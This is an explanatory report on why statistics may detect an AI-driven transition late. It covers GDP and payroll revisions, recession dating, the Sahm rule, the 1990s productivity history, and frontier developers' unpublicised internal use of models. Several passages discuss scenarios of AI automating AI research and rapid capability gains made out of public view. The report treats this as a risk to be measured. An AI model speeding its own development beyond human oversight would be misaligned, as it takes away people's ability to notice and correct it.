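# Lagging Economic Statistics and Unseen Internal AI Use as Obstacles to Early Detection

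## Why early detection of an AI-driven transition is in doubt

An AI-driven transition is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes the economy, or research on AI itself, advance much faster than before. Researchers disagree about whether one is coming and how abrupt it would be. They also have reason to doubt that governments and the public would notice its start. Official statistics take months to compile and are revised for years afterward, so a transition could be far along before the figures showed it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can also use those models before anyone else does, and this use may leave no public record.

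Steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics, and even then the measured gains in income were surprisingly modest, the economist Diane Coyle wrote in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). Researchers now disagree about how many companies use AI and whether it contributed to a recent pickup in US productivity growth, according to *A.I. Is Reshaping the Economy. Good Luck Measuring How*, a New York Times article excerpted by the blog beSpacific. In December 2025, Kevin Warsh, since picked to chair the US Federal Reserve, said that officials who look at the data will be late to realise that the country can grow faster without inflation, so they will have to make a bet. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* quotes the remark.

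A second, newer problem is that outsiders may not see the most advanced AI systems in use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them, and that some may only ever be used there. Companies have an incentive to keep them internal, because a model that speeds up a company's own researchers is worth more to it if competitors cannot use the same model. The paper cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which states that very little is publicly known about internal deployments.

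### The dispute over speed

Much of the interest in detection comes from a disagreement about how fast AI will change the economy and society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect transformative effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean small. They argue that a more capable model changes the economy through a long series of steps, each of which limits how fast the change can happen. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan set out four stages and matched each with the kind of evidence that measures it.

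| Stage | Example | Evidence | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (methods, capabilities) | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Innovation (products) | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool | Products less reliable than the models are capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
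| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

If the scheme is right, economic indicators are the last to change, so a government that watches only GDP (gross domestic product, the value of the goods and services an economy produces) would detect the transition late.

The stages also feed back on one another. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, contrasts a chess program with self-driving cars. The chess program, AlphaZero, needed about three hours of play against itself to surpass every human player. Waymo's cars build on some 20 years of development, because engineers had to test each version on real roads and learn from what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work resembles driving more than chess, so inventors must wait to learn from users. They cite a hospital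 tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

Headline adoption figures can mislead because they don't measure how much people use AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Assuming AI made those hours 25% more productive, overall labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion". It reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use has grown since these early figures, but people can still have access to a tool without changing how they work.

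Other researchers expect an abrupt change. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. A reply from the same team, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that worldwide human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. This has little effect on the growth of the total while AI's share is tiny, but the growth rate jumps once AI labour rivals human labour. The paper argues that the jump would be large enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

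In a hypothetical case, human effort grows by 4% a year and AI effort grows 500 times as fast, by 2,000%, which multiplies it by 21 each year. If AI starts at one thousandth of the total, combined effort grows by about 6% in the first year, which would seem unremarkable. It grows by about 44% in the second year and nearly sevenfold in the third. The only warning would be AI's share of the total, which was too small to matter two years earlier. However, this calculation measures effort, not output. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that other bottlenecks, such as the need for real-world data, would hold progress back however much cognitive labour AI supplied.

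Observers also disagree about where the effects would first appear. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said she worried most about a world in which companies apply AI almost exclusively to further AI research. Everyone else would then feel the effects late and suddenly. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

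The two camps predict much the same near future. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote. Both also thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. An observer therefore could not tell which camp was right from a quiet economy or a run of perfect test scores. The essay calls for measurements that could distinguish the two futures in advance, and both camps agree that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous.

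Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human help. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they list the prospects of self-improvement among the things that need evidence.

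Some of the disagreement is about what "arrival" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside its developer, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so their forecasts can be decades apart and both be correct.

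### Indicators, diffusion and the release gap

A lagging indicator is a statistic that moves only after the change it reflects has begun. Unemployment, the usual example, often keeps rising for months after a recession ends because employers wait to be sure of demand before they hire. Coyle calls GDP growth a lagging indicator of structural change "at best". A leading indicator tends to move before the change of interest, as building permits rise before builders finish new houses. High-frequency data are available daily, weekly or monthly with little delay, often from private records such as a bank's daily total of card payments. High-frequency data can still lag. For example, a daily count of lay-offs would lag if firms cut staff only long after AI had changed the work.

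Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms and households, so it covers the last two rows of the table above. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by the company that developed it, whether or not it has been released publicly. Stix and her co-authors define it more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The release gap is the time between a model's first substantial internal use and its public release. If a developer's engineers start to rely on a model in January and customers get it in May, the gap is four months. The gap stays open if the company never releases the model.

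### From event to recognition

Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the point at which observers can be reasonably confident of it. If an insurance company begins to process claims with AI in January, for example, the delay lasts until the effect has occurred, been recorded, been published, persisted after revision and become distinguishable from noise.

At first there may be nothing to detect. Staff have to learn the tool and managers have to rearrange the work around it, so claims per employee might not rise until the following year. This is the delay Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be long. Better statistics would not shorten it, because there is not yet an effect to measure.

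Even after AI has an economic effect, the records that statisticians collect can miss much of it. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so well over 90% of users made no subscription payment for national accountants to count. If an insurer's AI comes bundled with its office software, the purchase looks like any other software purchase. Even complete records of purchases and sales can miss a change in how people work. Coyle and Poquiz observe that if statisticians had kept such records during the Industrial Revolution, they would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system.

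Publication adds a delay because an agency must gather replies, process them and release the result. A yearly survey may not report a change from January until well into the next year. Agencies also revise published statistics as fuller data arrive, so a first estimate can show an acceleration that disappears a year later, or miss one that occurred. Working out what an official could have seen on a given date therefore requires real-time data, meaning the figures as they stood on that date.

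Finally, noise delays detection because productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so a single good year is weak evidence of a transition. Suppose that annual readings scatter around the true growth rate with a standard deviation of σ percentage points, and that the true rate rises by δ points. The average of n years has a standard error of σ/√n, so observers who require the rise to be at least twice that error need n ≥ (2σ/δ)² years of data. If σ is 1 point, a rise of half a point takes 16 years to confirm and a rise of 2 points takes one. This calculation assumes that observers know the old growth rate exactly and that each year's error is independent, so real cases are harder. Gradual transitions would be slow to confirm even if statistics were published immediately.

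Even with clean data, observers could misjudge the type of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a measure of AI's intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but finite at every date. The first three months, however, look like the start of a runaway process that would reach infinity at a fixed date. The paper adds that even a modest, linear speed-up could bring AI research to dangerous speeds, so observers could be wrong about the type of growth and still have reason for alarm.

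These obstacles overlap in practice, and a large effect can convince people before the statistics are revised. Most of them only postpone recognition, but a failure to record an effect can prevent it. Internal deployment is the clearest case. Suppose a new model lets a frontier developer's research staff do twice as much in a year, for the same salaries, chips and electricity. The company has sold nothing, so there is no price to record. National accountants generally value research that a firm does for itself at the sum of its costs, so recorded investment, in money terms, stays the same even though research has doubled. Some of the work might not count as investment at all, because, as Brookings' *Counting AI* notes, the accounts treat much of what firms spend on building models and curating data as ordinary operating costs.

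Indirect traces would remain. Coyle and Poquiz suggest that growth in national electricity output is a useful sign of AI use, because statisticians can readily measure it. But an electricity total does not show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or running experiments for its owner. The doubling would normally appear in the accounts only after the company released a better model and customers paid for it. The insurer's sequence would then start from the beginning, after the release gap had already passed.

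Outside researchers know roughly what evidence they would like to see instead. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers were asked which milestones would considerably change their minds. Several pointed to the length of task that AI can complete, or to a measured boost to researchers' productivity. Two named a decision by companies to keep their models internal for a competitive edge, which would be hard to observe from outside. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine having access to companies' own productivity trials, usage logs and staff surveys, and finding that AI systems were working at the level of team leads and moving around significant sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

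## How late official statistics have recognised recessions and recoveries

Economists have had more practice at detecting recessions than any other large change in an economy, and they know the usual signs. In the United States, they also have a record of how long each recession since 1980 took to recognise. That record roughly indicates how long detection takes when observers know what to look for. Much of the evidence comes from quarterly GDP and the monthly count of jobs, both of which statistical agencies revise several times.

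| Version | Quarterly GDP | Monthly jobs count |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | About 30 days after the quarter ends | About three weeks after the pay period surveyed |
| Second estimate | About 60 days after | One month after the first estimate |
| Third estimate | About 90 days after | Two months after the first estimate |
| Yearly correction | Each September | Each February, for the previous March |

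### The calendar of a GDP figure

The timetable above comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026), which produces the GDP figures and also publishes a comprehensive update about every five years. The first figure for January to March appears at the end of April, so a change that began in early January would not be included in any GDP figure for almost four months.

That first figure, the "advance" estimate, is partly a projection because BEA has only two of the quarter's three months for some source data and makes assumptions about the third. Later estimates replace those assumptions with fuller survey returns, and eventually with tax records and the Economic Census, which is conducted every five years.

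Nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so the bureau judges its early estimates by how much it later revises them. The usual measure is the mean absolute revision, the average size of the change regardless of its sign. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, calculated it for 1999 to 2022. The annualised growth rate of real GDP changed by an average of 1.21 percentage points between the advance estimate and the latest one, and by 1.19 points between the third estimate and the latest. Waiting two more months for the third estimate therefore brought users hardly any closer to the eventual figure. The larger corrections came with the annual and comprehensive updates, although some of those reflect new definitions rather than better data.

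Upward and downward revisions were about equally frequent and large, so the early estimates were not biased. Fixler and his co-authors also report that the advance estimate had the right sign 97% of the time. However, that test used nominal GDP, which grew by 4.6% a year on average, so its sign was seldom in doubt. Detecting an AI-driven acceleration requires knowing the size of growth as well as its direction. An extra half a percentage point of growth would be less than half the typical revision to a single quarter's growth estimate.

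Early estimates of US GDP growth have become steadier. BEA reports that the average revision from the advance to the third estimate was 0.52 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, and that it has more than halved since 2010–2014. Revisions to individual quarters can still be large enough to change how strong growth appears. The second estimate for the second quarter of 2026 lowered growth from 2.1% to 1.5%, according to Newsquawk's *US GDP Growth Rate 2nd Est (Q2 QQ) 1.5% vs. Exp. 1.5%*.

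### The calendar of a jobs figure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its jobs count much sooner. Each month it asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) explains that employers have 10 to 16 days to reply in time for the first estimate. In 2024, about 60% of active participants replied by then, 89% by the second estimate and 91% by the third. Since 2003, the average change between the first and third estimates has been 51,000 jobs.

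Once a year, BLS replaces its survey-based job total for March with a near-complete count, taken mostly from employers' unemployment insurance tax records. This benchmark revision removed 862,000 jobs from the March 2025 total, or 0.5%, according to BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The average revision over the previous ten years was 0.2%. BLS had published a preliminary estimate in September 2025 that the revision would remove 911,000 jobs, but it did not correct the official series until February 2026, eleven months after March 2025. Reuters reported that the same release cut job growth during 2025 by more than two thirds, from 584,000 to 181,000.

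The next correction looks much smaller. BLS's preliminary estimate lowers the March 2026 job count by 79,000, or 0.1% (*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, 2026), and the final figure is due in February 2027. Pinheiro and Quinlan's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) reports that statistical tests found no lasting change in the pattern of benchmark revisions. The 2025 revision was just outside the ±0.5% range that BLS has treated as normal.

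A benchmark revision corrects the level of employment but gives little indication of when the error arose. BLS spreads the difference evenly over the preceding year, applying one twelfth of it to the previous April, two twelfths to May, and so on up to the full amount in March. In the 2025 case this lowered each month's job growth by about 72,000. If employers had abruptly stopped hiring in October 2024, the corrected series would still show a gradual shortfall from April onward. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, observes that the monthly ups and downs produced by the original survey and its models therefore stay in the data permanently.

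New firms are another weak point, because they cannot enter the sample until at least a year after they hire their first employee. BLS estimates the net effect of openings and closures partly with a forecasting model, fitted to about five years of records ending a year before the month being estimated. Decker found that the model accounted for more than 70% of published private-sector job gains in the year to March 2025. He considers it impressively accurate in general, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the modelled part can make first estimates worse when the economy is changing rapidly in either direction. Since February 2026, BLS has also fed the current month's survey replies into the model, which should help it respond sooner.

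### How long recessions take to date

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, keeps the semi-official record of US recessions. Its Business Cycle Dating Committee picks the months when economic activity peaked before a recession and when it reached its trough. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists how long after each turning point the committee announced it. The delays for the last three recessions were as follows.

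| Turning point | Announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 months |
| Trough, November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 months |
| Peak, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months |
| Trough, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months |
| Peak, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months |
| Trough, April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 months |

Across the six recessions since 1980, the committee took an average of about 7 months to announce a peak and about 15 months to announce a trough. Some recessions were over before it announced that they had begun. The recession that began in July 1990 ended in March 1991, a month before the committee announced its start. The 2020 recession ended in April, and the committee announced its start in June. In 2001 the announcement came in the recession's final month.

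The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee deliberately waits before announcing when a recession began or ended. It defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, so it needs time to confirm that a decline has lasted long enough. It also allows time for the standard data revisions. The committee has never changed an announced date since its creation in 1978, and it could hardly have kept that record if it had relied on first estimates.

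The committee takes longer to identify troughs because a recovery can fail. If activity rises for a few months and then falls again, the committee has to decide whether the second fall is a new recession or a continuation of the old one, depending on how strong and long the upturn was. It treated the downturns of 1980 and 1981 as separate recessions partly because the economy had clearly recovered in between.

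The committee's delays overstate how long other people took to recognise recessions. In *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession*, written on the day of the 2008 announcement, Jeffrey Frankel, then a committee member, reports the common complaint that people in the real world had known about the recession for some time. Because the committee is writing a historical chronology, its delays are closer to an upper limit on how long detection takes than to a typical delay.

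Even people who knew there was a recession could badly misjudge its size. On 30 January 2009, BEA's advance estimate was that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. Four weeks later BEA revised the fall to 6.2%, explaining that inventories and exports had been much weaker than it had assumed. The estimate rose to 6.3% in March, then to 6.8%, and had reached 8.9% by July 2011. Without annualising, these revisions raised the estimated fall in output over the quarter from about 1% to about 2.3%. Congress passed its main stimulus act in mid-February 2009, when 3.8% was still the latest official figure.

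According to BEA, early figures are least dependable in a recession because some firms close, others fill in only part of a survey or stop answering voluntary ones, and the assumptions used to fill in missing months are based on more stable periods. The 2011 revisions left the timing of the recession unchanged but raised the total fall in GDP from 4.1% to 5.1%.

### Britain's vanished recession

Revisions can also show that an alarm was false. In April 2012 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that GDP had fallen by 0.2% in the first quarter, after a fall of 0.3% in the last quarter of 2011. Two consecutive quarterly falls count as a recession by the usual rule of thumb. Newspapers and politicians called this one a "double dip" because Britain had come out of the previous recession less than three years earlier. In June 2013, after the recession had been part of British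 political argument for fourteen months, the ONS revised the first quarter of 2012 from a small fall to no change, so there were no longer two consecutive falls.

The tiny change in the data mattered only because the two-quarter rule depends on whether growth is above or below zero. The NBER rejects the rule partly because small declines could satisfy it. The rule can also miss recessions, such as the American one of 2001, which did not include two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The NBER's committee avoids both errors by looking at several indicators and waiting, which causes the delay shown in the table above.

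### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much faster test in 2019. She wanted the government to send payments to households automatically at the start of a recession, which required a signal that nobody had to debate. The rule uses only the unemployment rate. If u_t is the rate in month t, its three-month average is

ū_t = (u_t + u_{t−1} + u_{t−2}) / 3

and the indicator compares this average with the lowest one in the previous twelve months:

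S_t = ū_t − min(ū_{t−1}, …, ū_{t−12})

The rule signals a recession when S_t reaches 0.5 percentage points. Averaging over three months removes some of the noise in the monthly rate. The comparison with a recent low accounts for differences in "normal" unemployment between decades.

In historical data, the rule signals at or near the start of every US recession since 1970, usually within a few months. For example, the three-month average unemployment rate reached a low of 4.43% in early 2007. Unemployment was 5.0% in both December 2007 and January 2008 and 4.9% in February, an average of 4.97%. The indicator for February was therefore 0.53, using the unemployment rates as they now stand. BLS published February's rate in early March, almost nine months before the NBER committee made its announcement.

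The test is fast partly because BLS publishes the unemployment rate soon after the month ends and later adjusts it only slightly, for seasonal patterns. Decker warns that this stability does not mean the rate is accurate. The rate has no benchmark revision because no complete count exists to check it against.

In August 2024 the Sahm rule gave a false alarm. The unemployment rate had been 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%, so the indicator stood at 0.53. It rose to 0.57 the next month and fell below the threshold again that autumn. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* include no peak after February 2020. Sahm had warned that the signal might mislead this time. Unemployment was rising largely because more people, including recent immigrants, had started looking for work, whereas in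 most recessions it rises because employers cut jobs.

With a stricter threshold of 0.6 points, the rule would have avoided the false alarm in 2024, but in 2008 it would have signalled a severe recession three months later, with the data for May instead of February. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on what a government does with the signal. A government that responds by mailing cheques to households can tolerate more false alarms than one that responds by preparing emergency powers.

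### Weaker data collection

All these methods depend on people and firms answering surveys, and fewer now do. The Congressional Research Service reports that the payroll survey's response rate fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024. This rate counts all the employers that BLS selected, whereas the much higher shares given earlier, up to 91%, leave out those that refused to take part or stopped replying.

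Low response makes estimates noisier, and it biases them if the missing firms are growing or shrinking at a different rate from the others. The evidence of harm is mixed. Decker found that monthly revisions in 2020–2025 were more than twice as large, relative to employment, as in 2015–2019, but these revisions come mostly from late replies and new seasonal adjustments, not directly from refusals. Any damage from refusals is more likely to appear in the benchmark, where Pinheiro and Quinlan found no break. Britain has fared worse, and in October 2023 the ONS suspended its main labour force estimates after response to the underlying survey fell below a fifth.

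Agencies also have less money to make up for the missing replies. The Journalist's Resource lists smaller BLS budgets among the survey's difficulties. In 2025 BLS stopped collecting consumer prices in Buffalo, Lincoln and Provo, saying it no longer had the resources to continue. Political pressure has grown as well. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report for July 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

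The federal government shutdown of autumn 2025 closed BLS for six weeks. BLS could still ask employers about October afterwards because they keep payroll records, but it could not ask households, because people do not reliably remember whether they were looking for work in a particular week. The Washington Times (2025) reported that BLS therefore never collected the October household survey, and that the Labor Department published no unemployment rate for a month for the first time. Most of October's consumer prices are also missing.

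Other figures arrived late. BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* moved the first productivity figures for the third quarter from 6 November to 8 January, a delay of nine weeks. The first GDP estimate for the same quarter came out on 23 December, 84 days after the quarter ended, and BEA (2025) published two estimates instead of three. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) reported growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, which was unusually fast, in a year of heavy AI investment.

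The missing month also affects the Sahm rule long after the shutdown. The rule averages three consecutive monthly unemployment rates, so nobody can calculate its averages for October, November or December 2025 in the normal way, and those averages remain in its twelve-month comparison until the end of 2026. BLS also lost some household spending data because of the shutdown, and in June 2026 it announced that it would adjust the survey's weights to make up for the gap.

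### What carries over to AI

Official statistics on an AI-driven transition would have the same delays. At best, a change in employment would first appear within weeks and a change in GDP within months, and corrections would follow for years. Nowcasts can shorten the wait for the first figure, but not for the later corrections. Agencies would also still fill gaps in the data using recent patterns. If AI allowed new companies to start with far fewer employees, for example, the BLS model of business openings and closures would keep adding jobs at close to the old rate for a time.

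In other respects, the experience with recessions makes early detection look easier than it would be for AI. Sahm could choose a threshold of 0.5 because she had half a century of recessions to test it on. There has been no previous AI-driven transition, so nobody can know how many false alarms a proposed threshold would produce, or how many months earlier it would detect the change. Even well-tested rules can fail. In 2024 a change in who was looking for work was enough to break the link between rising unemployment and recession, and AI could alter that link more thoroughly.

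The economic signs of an AI-driven transition may be ambiguous. In a recession, output, income, spending and employment usually fall together, which the NBER committee relies on when it weighs them. If AI let firms produce more with fewer workers, output would rise while employment fell. Observers could read these figures as a productivity boom, a weak labour market or a measurement error, and later revisions might support any of these readings. The early stages of a gradual transition could also look like an ordinary upturn.

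An abrupt transition would be easier to recognise. The committee took only four months to date the peak of February 2020, its fastest decision, because the fall in activity was so large and widespread that it did not need to wait to see how long it lasted. It even used weekly unemployment insurance claims, which it normally gives little weight. The data were no better than usual in 2020, and the first payroll estimate for March was off by 672,000 jobs, but errors of that size were small compared with the collapse. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, revisions of about a percentage point would not hide it for long, provided that the accounts captured the extra output.

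## Why productivity figures register a new technology late

If AI changes the economy, productivity growth should eventually rise. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output not explained by hours of work or by capital, such as machines and buildings, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology and efficiency. Electricity and computers raised productivity only long after engineers had shown that they worked.

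### Electric motors and computers

Inventors demonstrated the electric lamp in 1879, and the first central power stations followed in 1881. By the turn of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The economic historian Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that motors took roughly two more decades to pass 50% of factory power, and that manufacturing productivity benefited only around then.

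Much of the delay came from the design of factory buildings. Greenspan (1996) summarised David's explanation in *Technological advances and productivity*, a speech he gave as chair of the US Federal Reserve. Steam engines drove machinery through vertical belts, so manufacturers had built tall, narrow factories. Replacing the engine with an electric motor in the same building brought little improvement. The large gains came when manufacturers built new plants that spread out horizontally, and it took a generation for enough of them to do so.

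David was responding to a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had described in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*). David pointed out that in 1990 the first microprocessor was about as old as the first power station had been in 1900. On that comparison, it was too early to expect a productivity gain from computers.

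Other economists thought there was less to explain because computers were still a small share of GDP and of the capital stock, a position that *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed among others. In standard growth accounting, a type of capital's contribution to growth is its share of national income multiplied by its growth rate, so a widely used technology can still add too little to show up in the total. If computers earned 1% of income, for example, and the stock of them grew by 20% a year, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

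### The American acceleration of the 1990s

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) reports that US labour productivity grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3% again from 1996. These averages were calculated with hindsight, and the real-time data available to economists in the late 1990s looked very different.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the productivity figures as they stood each January and the long-run forecasts economists published at about the same time. The table below gives two of those forecasts, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and a survey of professional forecasters. The last column shows how the estimate of productivity growth for 1996 changed.

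| Start of year | CBO forecast of long-run growth | Professional forecasters | Growth in 1996, as then published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In early 1997, about a year after productivity growth began to accelerate, the official data suggested that it had slowed. Economists had little reason to raise their forecasts, and some lowered them. They came to accept the acceleration mostly between 1999 and 2000, about four years after it began. In September 1999, Plosser (1999) still described the belief in a lasting resurgence as held "in some corners".

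Part of the jump in 2000 came from a change in measurement. In late 1999 BEA began to count software purchases as investment, which added them to GDP. Edge and her co-authors cite an official analysis that this and other changes of method raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 points a year for 1987–1994 and 0.2 points for 1995–1998. The new methods therefore made growth look stronger across the decade but made its acceleration look slightly smaller. The professional forecasters' average long-run forecast rose by 0.7 points in 2000, and they attributed about 0.2 points of that to the revision. Most of the rise must therefore have had other causes, such as another year of strong growth.

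The slowdown of the 1970s took at least as long to recognise. The president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its forecast of long-run productivity growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Kahn and Rich note the common view that this delay contributed to double-digit inflation by leading policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and to set interest rates too low.

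#### Greenspan's bet

Kevin Warsh has said that officials will have to bet on faster growth before the data confirm it, as Greenspan did in 1996. Unemployment was falling that year, and a substantial minority of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee wanted to raise interest rates to prevent inflation. Greenspan persuaded the committee to hold the rate at 5.25% because he believed that information technology had raised the economy's capacity. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that the first estimates showed four-quarter productivity growth slowing from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later, while the revised data show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%.

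Greenspan doubted that computers were useless, for two reasons. He thought companies needed time to adapt to them, as they had with electric motors. He also distrusted the output figures, because statisticians need a stable unit to measure output and many modern products lack one. A tonne of cold-rolled steel is much the same from year to year, but it is harder to say what a unit of software is, or how the price of cataract surgery has changed when the operation is so different from what it was twenty years earlier. In a speech republished by the Minneapolis Fed as *Improving Our Understanding of Productivity*, he said it was "simply not credible" that unincorporated businesses had gone many years without any productivity growth, which is what the official figures implied.

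*How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2012) reconstructs how the Federal Open Market Committee came to recognise the acceleration in productivity. Anecdotes from businesses came first, followed by distrust of the data and forecasts, and finally the revisions. According to *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth*, Greenspan recalled in 2004 that precursors such as new orders had emerged before the rise was obvious in official productivity data.

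Inflation stayed low, as Greenspan had predicted, and unemployment fell to 4.7% by December 1997. However, later data supported only part of his criticism of the statistics. FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares estimates of average productivity growth between 1989 and 1995. The estimate was 0.89% in September 1996, 1.40% in February 2000 and 1.51% in June 2026. Revisions added about 0.6 percentage points, but growth in those years was still about half the rate that followed. Most of the weakness that puzzled Solow and Greenspan seems to have been real.

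#### Why forecasters changed their minds slowly

The forecasters' caution was reasonable given how erratic productivity growth is. Edge and her co-authors found that a simple rule, based on a statistical method called the Kalman filter, reproduced the forecasts well:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (this year's growth − old estimate)

Their main version sets λ at 0.115, so when growth is one percentage point higher than expected, a forecaster raises the long-run estimate by 0.115 points. If growth stays at its new rate, the estimate will have moved 46% of the way to that rate after five years and will pass halfway in the sixth. A weight this low is best when the typical yearly change in the trend is only about one eighth of the typical temporary fluctuation. A higher weight would have detected the 1990s shift sooner but produced more false alarms. With λ at about 0.22, the estimate swung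 from 2.6% in 2001 to 2.2% in 2002 and 3.2% in 2004.

Even after the event, with data up to 2003, a standard test for a single break in productivity growth outside farming gave a p-value of about 10%, which most economists would not accept as proof.

Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, tried to shorten the delay by adding data on pay and consumption. In standard growth theory, hourly pay and consumption per hour worked grow at the same long-run rate as productivity, so a shift that appears in all three series is less likely to be noise. Their model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth or a low-growth state. They later put trend growth at 2.9% in the high state and 1.3% in the low state. Productivity data alone could not establish that the economy had switched. With the other series, the model would have detected the change within two years, although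 the switch became fairly certain only with data through the end of 1999.

This test somewhat overstates the model's reliability, because Kahn and Rich designed the model after the acceleration they tested it on. The model's next warning came in 2005, when weak pay data raised the estimated probability of a return to low growth. BLS then revised pay upward, which removed the warning, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong. But the warning may have been right, because Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2017), in *Tracking the Slowdown in Long-Run GDP Growth*, later found that long-run US growth had slowed, mostly before the recession that began in December 2007, and that weaker productivity growth appeared to be the cause.

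AI could also undermine the method, which assumes that pay keeps up with productivity in the long run. If AI shifted income from workers to owners of capital, productivity could accelerate while pay stagnated, and the weak pay would count as evidence against the acceleration.

#### Revision and hindsight

Productivity growth is especially prone to revision because statisticians calculate it as a residual. If output grows by 2% and hours worked by 1%, output per hour grows by about 1%. If statisticians later revise output growth to 2.5%, productivity growth rises to about 1.5%. A 25% increase in estimated output growth therefore raises estimated productivity growth by about 50%.

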